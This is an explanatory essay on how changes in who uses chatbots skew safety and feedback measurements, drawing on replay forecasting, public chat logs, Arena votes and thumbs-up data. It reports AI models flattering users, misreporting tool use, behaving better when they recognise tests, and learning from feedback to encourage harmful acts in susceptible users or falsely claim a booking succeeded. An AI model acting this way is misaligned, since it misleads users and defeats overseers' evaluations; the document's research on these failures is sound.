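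OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in recent use. A change in who was having those conversations could have contributed to that drop. But when OpenAI tested both versions on the same set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. A change in users can't explain that increase, so it is good evidence that the model had changed.

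### Testing a new model on old conversations

People who write fixed tests choose hard cases on purpose, so the failure rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will meet a failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to solve this by replaying real conversations using models it hasn't yet released.

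They start with a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. For each message, they delete everything after it and have the new model write the next response. Another model checks the response for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The share of bad responses is the forecast. After release, they repeat the measurement on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecast was.

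Replaying conversations has several advantages over inventing prompts. Common requests appear more often than rare ones, as they do in real use, and nobody has to think of every possible failure beforehand. Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. When asked to distinguish tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests.

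OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would have been 15 or about 7. In the 13 cases where a rate of prohibited content changed by at least half, replaying predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 times for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts.

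For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall as replaying, although replaying was usually better when rates changed substantially. Replaying also can't be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The forecast is for the people and questions that the earlier model attracted. If the replay is otherwise accurate, its error is

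forecast − actual rate = sum over kinds of request of (old share − new share) × new model's failure rate

Suppose an earlier model was known for refusing sensitive medical questions, which made up 2% of its messages. In testing, the new model fails on 5% of these questions and 0.1% of all others, so the forecast failure rate is about 0.2%. Users then hear that the new model is more helpful, and sensitive medical questions rise to 10% of messages. The actual failure rate is 0.59%, about three times the forecast, although the model fails on each kind of question at the same rate as in the test.

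Williams and colleagues measured the effect of changes in conversations on their forecasts. They had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2 and to others started with GPT-5.4 itself. The difference between the two sets of results would have accounted for forecasts being off by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

The largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

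It's reassuring that the change in conversations had a smaller effect, but both models belonged to the same series and served users of the same product. Williams and colleagues don't claim that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. A scandal or a much less restrictive policy might change the mix of users more than this upgrade did.

Williams and colleagues also found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI updated the models' instructions during these periods, so the users may not have caused the variation. Forecasts based on the most recent conversations might be more accurate, but they would still miss questions that people had stopped asking ChatGPT.

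Even when someone does ask, a refusal can cut the record short. If the old model refused and the user left, the replay can show how the new model would answer that one message, but not the 20 messages the user might have sent after a helpful answer, or any failure that would have appeared among them. Early experiments with replaying several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but they still began with conversations people had chosen to have with the older model.

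Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to a user's history, and people who don't allow their data to be used to improve models. The sample also lacked business accounts and conversations with attached files, such as a question about an uploaded medical scan. They applied the same filters to the conversations they used to check the forecasts, so a forecast could match the measured rate closely and still be wrong for the people and conversations left out.

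Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private logs, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that public logs also gave useful forecasts, though they expected fewer sensitive uses in chats that people had volunteered to share.

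## Who supplies the public chat logs and Chatbot Arena votes

Public chat logs come from people who let researchers publish their conversations in exchange for free use of a chatbot. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two logs that Kireyev used to study refusals, both came from such users.

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe putting two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and programs. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm in a pop-up that the researchers could publish what they typed. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's website, which was also free and required no registration. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. They could chat with one model, compare two models of their choice, or compare two unnamed models in Chatbot Arena,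 as LMArena was then called.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | 25, with about half the conversations going to Vicuna-13B |
| Share in English | 53% | 78% |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% | 3.08% |

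Neither release includes users' ages or occupations. Zhao and colleagues think most of their visitors had some connection to IT because of where the chatbots were hosted. They also think links posted on Reddit brought in extra people from a few forums. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. WildChat's GPT-4 chatbot was closed from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, so anyone who came only for GPT-4 is missing from those months.

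The share of flagged content depends heavily on how it is counted. In WildChat, 10.46% of user messages were flagged by at least one of two detection tools, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 5.4% of conversations contained at least one flagged message, which isn't comparable with WildChat's per-message rates. The last row of the table uses the same tool and unit for both logs, although the LMSYS figure comes from a sample of only 1,000 examples.

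### Why a free, anonymous site attracts different requests

People who ask ChatGPT for explicit stories while logged in could lose their accounts, which isn't a risk on an anonymous site. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity attracts people who would avoid such conversations on sites that require registration. Of the user messages in WildChat that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual. Free access also matters to people who can't pay for the official product or can't easily get it. About 30% of WildChat's conversations came from Russia, China and Hong Kong.

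Publishing the chats has the opposite effect, because someone with a frightening diagnosis or a client's contract has good reason not to paste it where strangers will read it. The logs may therefore contain more sexual role-play and less private distress than ChatGPT conversations do, so no single adjustment to the overall flagged rate would turn it into an estimate for ChatGPT.

A few people can also account for much of the misuse. One prompt in WildChat, which tells the model to become an unrestricted writer of explicit stories, appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. A misuse rate per message gives these users far more weight than a rate per person would.

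Two models can have very different users, even on one website. In the LMSYS log, Zheng and colleagues counted a flagged user message in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B and 3.2% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. The larger model gave a flagged answer in 22% of its conversations and the smaller one in 2.7%. Most of that gap reflects what people asked the models, since flagged user messages were seven times as common with the larger one. Among conversations with such a message, the share with a flagged answer was 95% for the larger model and 85% for the smaller.

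Users may have heard that Vicuna-33B would write sexual material, in which case its reputation changed a safety metric. But a few heavy users or automated scripts could have produced the same numbers. The LMSYS release has no user identifiers, as Kireyev notes, so outside researchers can't tell how many people were involved.

Many LMSYS visitors also came to test models rather than to get something done. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analysed the 777,453 English LMSYS conversations and found that adversarial and explicit prompts were concentrated near the start. WildChat's users more often had a task of their own. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both logs, found a cluster of WildChat requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS.

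### Casual or unusually skilled?

Anthropic (2026) wrote that public datasets "skew toward more casual use" and may not reflect how most people use AI. The comment appears in its account of a pilot programme in which outside research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026.

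The researchers never read the conversations. They wrote a question, such as what kind of guidance the person wanted, and Claude answered it for every conversation. Anthropic's software grouped the answers into categories and reported the size of each. Because nobody could check the categories against the original text, the researchers first tested their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contained less casual and creative use.

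The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. A researcher using only WildChat might have underestimated how often a wrong answer could matter.

Hicke and Tomlinson reached an apparently opposite conclusion when they compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that WildChat over-represented highly proficient "power users". Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations but 3.5% of Copilot's, and programming made up 14.5% of WildChat's but 5.1% of Copilot's. Travel was more common on Copilot, at 3.2% compared with 0.6% on WildChat. WildChat's mix of topics was most similar to the mix among Copilot's heaviest users.

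Both descriptions can be right because the comparisons differ. WildChat looks casual beside Claude in 2026, which many people use for work, and expert beside a 2024 search assistant that many people used for looking up simple facts. The right correction for WildChat therefore depends on which product's users a researcher wants to know about.

WildChat's mix of traffic also changed. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later months of near-identical prompts for tasks such as translation, apparently from programs using the site as a free API. They therefore dropped everything from September 2024 onwards. Including those months would lower a measured harm rate even if people's conversations were no safer, because scripts rarely send dangerous requests.

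Anthropic's pilot uses a company's actual customers, so it doesn't need a substitute crowd. It is slow and expensive to run, and Anthropic hasn't yet decided how far it can expand the pilot. Like the company's own reports, it leaves out people who were deterred from using Claude, because it covers only conversations that people chose to have with Claude.

### Praise for breaking the rules

Neither log came with ratings, but people often react to an answer in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) searched both logs for such reactions. It counted "Great job!" as positive feedback. Negative feedback included corrections, complaints, rewordings of the request and demands for missing detail.

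In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read the examples and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inadequate request. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS were jailbreaks, in which users complimented the model to encourage it to continue with something harmful.

The size of this effect is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini classified the feedback. When it labelled complete conversations as praise, negative feedback or neither, it matched Liu and colleagues' hand labels only 55% of the time. But the manual reading supports the basic point that a user's approval can be a sign of a safety failure.

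In a hypothetical example, the model carries out a harmful request in 5% of a site's conversations. Users praise the model in 6% of those conversations and 2% of the others, so harmful compliance accounts for 14% of all praise. If the site becomes known as an easy place for jailbreaks and the share of harmful conversations rises to 10%, harmful compliance accounts for 25% of praise. A developer who trained a model to repeat whatever earned praise would then be teaching it more harmful behaviour, even though the model and each kind of user behaved the same way as before.

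Refusals made up about 2.5% of the sampled responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the rate was about the same whether users praised the response, criticised it or did neither. Liu and colleagues conclude that people generally give feedback on unsatisfactory answers rather than on refusals.

This doesn't show that people mind refusals less. Each sample had 1,000 responses, and even the LMSYS samples contained only about 25 refusals, too few to reveal a moderate difference. Kireyev found that complaints were much more common after refusals, but counted rewordings separately, while Liu and colleagues included them in negative feedback. The logs also capture feedback only when a user sends another message, so they understate the dissatisfaction of users who close the page after a refusal.

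The same requirement gives more weight to people who persist. In the LMSYS conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of what a developer could learn from these reactions comes from users who kept going through long conversations.

### Training and testing on the logs

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of training small models on this feedback. One method, which rewarded responses that drew praise and penalised those that drew criticism, gave mixed results. Trained this way on LMSYS data, Vicuna-7B still scored 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, but its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, a harder test drawn from real requests.

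Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers to address the users' objections, then trained the small models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B's score rose from 6.09 to 6.86 on MT-Bench but fell to 23.4 on WildBench. Training it on new answers to randomly chosen prompts, without using feedback, raised its WildBench score to 28.7. One explanation they offer is that the model learned from the criticism to guess at unspoken wishes, which makes its answers worse when a request is already clear.

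These experiments measured general quality rather than safety, but they suggest that developers shouldn't label an answer as good just because a user praised it. Checking praised answers for harmful content before training would remove the most obvious problem, but persistent users would still have too much weight.

For safety testing, the logs are more useful as a source of prompts than of failure rates. Zheng and colleagues found that among LMSYS conversations with a flagged request, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a flagged answer in 54% and GPT-4 in 30%, which makes GPT-4 look much safer. When they gave both models the same 50 jailbreak conversations, however, each failed on 34%. The sample was small and the researchers had picked especially strong attempts, but a fixed set of prompts ensures that both models face the same requests.

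The logs can also help forecast how often a model will misbehave in real use. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each respond to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes WildChat useful to outsiders who have no better data, but they don't know whether it would work as well for other companies' models, because all of its conversations were with OpenAI's.

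Cleaning a dataset after collection can remove the conversations a safety study needs. The largest public release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025, leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). Anyone using it to measure how often people ask for harmful content would get far too low a rate. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from an earlier release but dropped adversarial and explicit conversations, along with those where the model refused immediately. These exclusions make sense for a study of how ordinary conversations go wrong, but the resulting failure rate doesn't cover people the model refused immediately, who may be among the most likely to leave.

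### Blind votes from people who chose to visit

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote before they learn which models wrote the two answers. They can pick a winner, declare a tie or vote "both are bad". Hiding the names prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote, and because both models answer the same prompt, neither benefits from having easier users.

But blind voting doesn't determine who visits or what they ask. Zheng and colleagues describe publishing regular leaderboards to keep people interested, which would appeal most to those who enjoy comparing models. If these visitors ask many programming questions, a model good at programming will rise in the ranking. Pasch's finding that voters penalise refusals and Kireyev and Vitorino's market model both use votes from these visitors.

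The French government runs a similar site and is unusually open about who is missing from it. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Visitors tick a consent box but create no account and give no personal details. This makes it easy to take part, but the operators can't weight the votes to match the population because they don't know anyone's age, job or education.

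Termignon and colleagues believe visitors to their site are more interested in AI than most people, and that promotion through schools and other institutions reinforces this. Science and education account for 32% of the topics. People also hold back work-related and confidential questions because the site may publish them. Before each release, the operators remove every conversation that seems to contain personal data, together with its votes. This removes about 5% of conversations, probably including many of the more personal ones.

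People who visit the site may also behave differently there than they would elsewhere. They may type short prompts to test a model instead of asking for help they need, and the site's emphasis on French may encourage questions about French culture. For all these reasons, Termignon and colleagues advise treating the site's leaderboard as indicative.

The mix of people using compar:IA may soon change a great deal. Pix, a French online platform for digital skills, has added the site to its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. The site had about 300,000 visitors in its first 16 months. If students prefer simpler explanations than earlier visitors did, some models could climb the leaderboard without having improved.

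### Harsher votes on unchanged models

A change in who is rating is a natural explanation when an unchanged model's scores fall, and the usual one when a product's ratings fall. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this explanation on 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between models that didn't change, which were dated versions that companies promise not to alter and open models whose files are fixed.

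The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share went up in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking of the models barely moved in 2024, the period with the most data. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and the monthly trend was 0.00 points. This makes sense if each voter has a minimum standard. Suppose two answers deserve 5 and 6 out of 10. A voter who requires at least 4 picks the second, and one who requires at least 7 rejects both, but the second answer is better either way. The ranking was less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points, though Arena had few votes then.

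Such a rise could come from a change in who votes or from the same voters becoming harsher. If lenient voters choose "both are bad" 10% of the time and strict voters 30%, an increase in strict voters from 25% to 65% of the crowd would raise the overall share from 15% to 23% without anyone changing their standards. The share would rise by the same amount if the crowd stayed the same and every voter became 8 points more likely to choose "both are bad". Following individual voters distinguishes the two explanations, because each voter's rate would stay the same under the first and rise under the second.

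| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Same voter identifier, seen over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same identifier judging the same pair again | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

The second and third rows are strong evidence that a changing crowd doesn't explain everything, but the last row leaves open that it explains something. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, perhaps because they had already used better AI elsewhere or were different kinds of people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. Subtracting one row from another doesn't give the crowd's contribution, because the rows describe different voters. The identifiers in the second row make up only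 6% of the total but account for 29% of the votes, and they belong to people keen enough to come back.

It is hard to tell whether a rise in "both are bad" votes comes from new voters or stricter standards, as the final week shows. On 7 August 2024, Arena's traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 votes a day, and the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 8.7 percentage points. The additional votes made up less than a quarter of the new total. If they had caused the whole increase, the people casting them would have had to reject both answers about 38 points more often than everyone else, which seems unlikely. Removing that week lowers the main estimate only to 1.56.

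Chen and colleagues also tested whether something other than the crowd or its standards could explain the rise. After they adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, the rise was about 1.6 points a month, and it was 1.3 for easy English questions. It also persisted within periods when the website's design didn't change. But the data don't include the text of the prompts, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical questions, and people may have started asking harder questions in ways the labels missed.

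Hicke and Tomlinson found that newcomers caused most of the change in how people used Copilot. Their finding and these results seem to conflict, but may both hold, because their study measured what people ask for and this one measured how people judge the answers. Someone could keep asking for the same kind of help for a year while expecting much more from it.

### What a voter identifier can show

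The comparison within voters depends on how well Arena's identifiers distinguish individual people. Arena derives them from network addresses, and one address may serve a household, an office or a university. If a lenient student graduates and a strict one arrives, the votes from their shared address become harsher although neither student changed. Someone who votes from home and from a phone can also be counted as two voters.

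Zhao and colleagues found that some WildChat users' IP addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 WildChat addresses that looked like shared networks because they had very many conversations or appeared in several countries or languages. Those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations.

Chen and colleagues' results hold up fairly well against this objection. Dropping the most active 1% of identifiers, which should include many large shared networks, reduced the rise within identifiers only from 1.90 to 1.83 points a month. Smaller shared addresses would remain in the data. Measuring how much of the rise came from individuals changing their minds would require user accounts or a panel of known people who rate the same answers at intervals.

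### Fixed reference pairs as a correction

A platform can correct for much of the drift, without knowing who caused it, by keeping some unchanged models in the voting as a reference. Suppose "both are bad" votes rise from 17% to 25% on a company's model, and from 17% to 23% on pairs of these unchanged models over the same months. Then 6 of the 8 percentage points reflect changes in the voters or their questions, and the other 2 need another explanation.

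Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models with many votes. Seventeen appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly drift using only pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. The average rise fell to 0.19 points, though three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

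The same approach could help with safety labels. If a developer's raters call 3% of answers unacceptable one year and 4% the next, the model may have gotten worse or the raters may have become stricter. Having the current raters judge a saved set of last year's answers would help show which happened. Without this check, a training set that combines both years' labels could mix two different standards.

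Reference pairs work only if a change in the voters affects the reference models and the tested model alike. Suppose a site becomes popular with people trying to get explicit stories. They will reject a strict model's refusals much more often than earlier voters did, but may judge a permissive model about the same. If all the reference models are permissive, the correction wouldn't account for this shift, and the strict model would seem to have gotten worse. The reference models therefore need a range of refusal policies. Chen and colleagues also suggest saving fixed prompts with their answers, so that a change in what visitors ask wouldn't affect the reference.

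## Who presses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons

People visit Chatbot Arena to compare models, but most people use ChatGPT or Claude to get help with a task. They can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, or ignore both. Developers use these clicks to judge new versions of a model and sometimes to train them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on these clicks. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the chatbot had started flattering people.

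### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and made other changes, including to how the model uses memory. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

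Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to give the users' positive reaction more weight than the testers' concerns.

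*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from New York Times interviews with OpenAI employees. People in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that the new version validated people too readily and tried too hard to keep them talking.

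The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

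The previous version also flattered users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and one of those was the version OpenAI had just restored. The A/B test therefore probably compared two flattering chatbots, so it couldn't have shown whether people would prefer a candid one.

### Unusual raters or ordinary people?

OpenAI hasn't reported who pressed the buttons or what their conversations were about. The flattery may have come from an unrepresentative group of raters, because people who enjoy praise may click more often. It may also be that people in general favor agreement, at least right after reading it.

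A developer can't tell from the clicks alone which of these explanations is right. Suppose 1,000 people each read a flattering answer and a candid one, and a few click thumbs-up on the one they prefer. If 400 prefer the flattering answer and 5% of them click, while 600 prefer the candid answer and 2% of them click, the flattering answer gets 20 clicks and the candid one gets 12. The counts would be the same if 625 people preferred the flattering answer, 375 preferred the candid one, and 3.2% of each group clicked.

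The two explanations call for different remedies. If the raters are unusual, the developer can ask a random sample of users or give more weight to ratings from the kinds of people who rarely click. If most people like agreement, even a representative sample would teach the model the same flattery.

The A/B test is some evidence that the raters' tastes weren't the whole problem. The new version also did better on the number of people who returned each day, which a company can count without anyone pressing a button. But the employees who described the result gave no figures, and a small group of very attached users could have raised the average.

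The complaints after the release are weak evidence that most people disliked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who were also self-selected. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If only 0.1% of them hated the change, that would have been 500,000 people, enough to fill social media with complaints but too small a share to stand out in an A/B test.

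Some people may also have liked the flattery at first and tired of it later. OpenAI's emphasis on short-term feedback fits this explanation, but the complaints started on the day of the full release, which doesn't fit.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about behavior even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which users interested in giving feedback could try some models before release. These volunteers would also be self-selected. They might resemble the vocal users who quickly noticed the flattery, so they would be good at catching it again. But people who rely on ChatGPT for comfort seem less likely to sign up, and OpenAI was worried about the update's effects on them.

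### Which messages earn a heart

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the Meta AI chatbot, where users can hold down on a message and choose a heart, called a Love reaction. About 0.1% of its messages received one. The hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

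Han and colleagues trained a program to predict which responses would earn a heart. They treated every response without a heart as a negative example. A correct spreadsheet formula was therefore labeled the same as an answer the user hated if the person who received it closed the app without leaving a heart.

The researchers then used the predictions as a reward when training a chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least 1 million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. From a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% rise would take hearts from 10 to about 13 in every 10,000 messages. The chatbot became better at pleasing people who give hearts, but the test measured very little about the people who received the other 9,987 messages.

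The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model began ending responses with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to get more hearts. Giving more weight to hearts also lowered the model's helpfulness scores, and both versions trained on hearts scored worse on safety than the version trained without them.

The program sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe answers barely helped, so Han and colleagues kept those examples and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. A company that trained on hearts alone would push its model towards compliance and would probably attract more users who wanted a compliant model.

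Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often were more likely to stay. A new user's odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of their first-day messages that received hearts was 10 percentage points higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. Han and colleagues adjusted for the number of prompts people sent on the first day, but people who enjoy chatting with an AI may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. If so, earning more hearts wouldn't necessarily make more people stay.

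### High ratings for conversations that could mislead people

Anthropic has compared users' ratings with what happened in the conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call someone disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next, the researchers measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead to one of these outcomes.

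They examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One version of Claude filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these rates for the severe cases:

| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
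| Value judgment distortion | The user hands over moral judgments systematically | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These figures are approximate. In over 95% of checked cases, Claude's rating was within one level of a human's, but that standard would count a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. The filter also discarded just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

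The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. A model used mainly for coding because of its reputation could therefore have a low overall rate even if it gave terrible advice about breakups. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between companies partly because different models attract different people.

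To learn how users felt about these conversations, the researchers ran the same analysis on a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic warns that people who give feedback may not be representative and that they probably rate unusually good or bad conversations most often. Pressing either button sends the company the full conversation, which could discourage people from rating their most private ones.

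For all three types of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Topic doesn't seem to explain this, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who felt uneasy about Claude's certainty may also have left without rating the conversation.

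When the transcript suggested that the harm had actually happened, approval fell below average if people seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a former partner a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. This drop is partly built into the measure, since the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Someone who doesn't realize that a belief is false has no reason to press thumbs-down, so an operator couldn't find this kind of harm by looking for unhappy users.

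The rated conversations also seem to have differed from ordinary ones. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgments in the 1.5 million ordinary conversations, but they found enough in the smaller rated set to calculate an approval rate. Timing could explain some of that difference, because the rated set covered a year and the ordinary set only a week.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had it score up to 32 responses to each of 360 invented prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring response didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. The raters appeared to prefer such answers and the model's scores didn't favor them, but using the model in training wouldn't have removed them.

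### Why ratings couldn't explain the rise

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year. It rose sharply around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. But the increase continued gradually over several months, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that the new models alone couldn't explain it.

People discussed risky topics more often, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more trusting of Claude and more willing to tell it about their problems. More vulnerable people may also have started giving feedback. New models could contribute to both changes by affecting who uses Claude and how users behave.

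Better models could raise the rate of disempowerment potential among rated conversations by giving people less to complain about. In an invented example, 1,000 rated conversations include 500 in which Claude failed at a basic task and 20 with disempowerment potential, a rate of 2%. If a better model reduces the basic failures to 200 and everything else stays the same, 700 conversations are rated, and the same 20 cases make up 2.9% of them.

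Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations for this comparison because Anthropic keeps unrated ones for only a limited time, so they couldn't check whether the same rise occurred among people who never pressed a button. Running old and new models on the same saved conversations, or following the same users over time, would have helped separate the models' effect from changes in their users.

### Training a model to exploit a few users

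Earlier experiments had shown how training a model on approval could affect a susceptible minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, talk to simulated users, while another language model supplied the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained Llama on those ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations and ratings.

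In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a small group, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this group was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Being a small minority didn't protect these users. In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, a shrinking group lost influence over training because a single rule had to serve everyone. A language model, by contrast, can pick up cues about each user and adjust its answers, so it could gain approval from the 2% without losing any from the other 98%.

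The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test prompts didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful answers. Testing it with a random sample of 100 people could miss those answers too, since the sample has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behavior. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios but backfired in one, where a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model originally learned to say the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really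 wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what the susceptible ones would reward. The results therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. The training also worked on Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are now old and small.

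In a real product, a susceptible group's influence would also depend on how often its members press the buttons. If they made up 2% of users and were ten times as likely as everyone else to rate an answer, they would provide 17% of the ratings. A chatbot with a reputation for being a supportive friend might attract more such users.

### Correcting for who clicks

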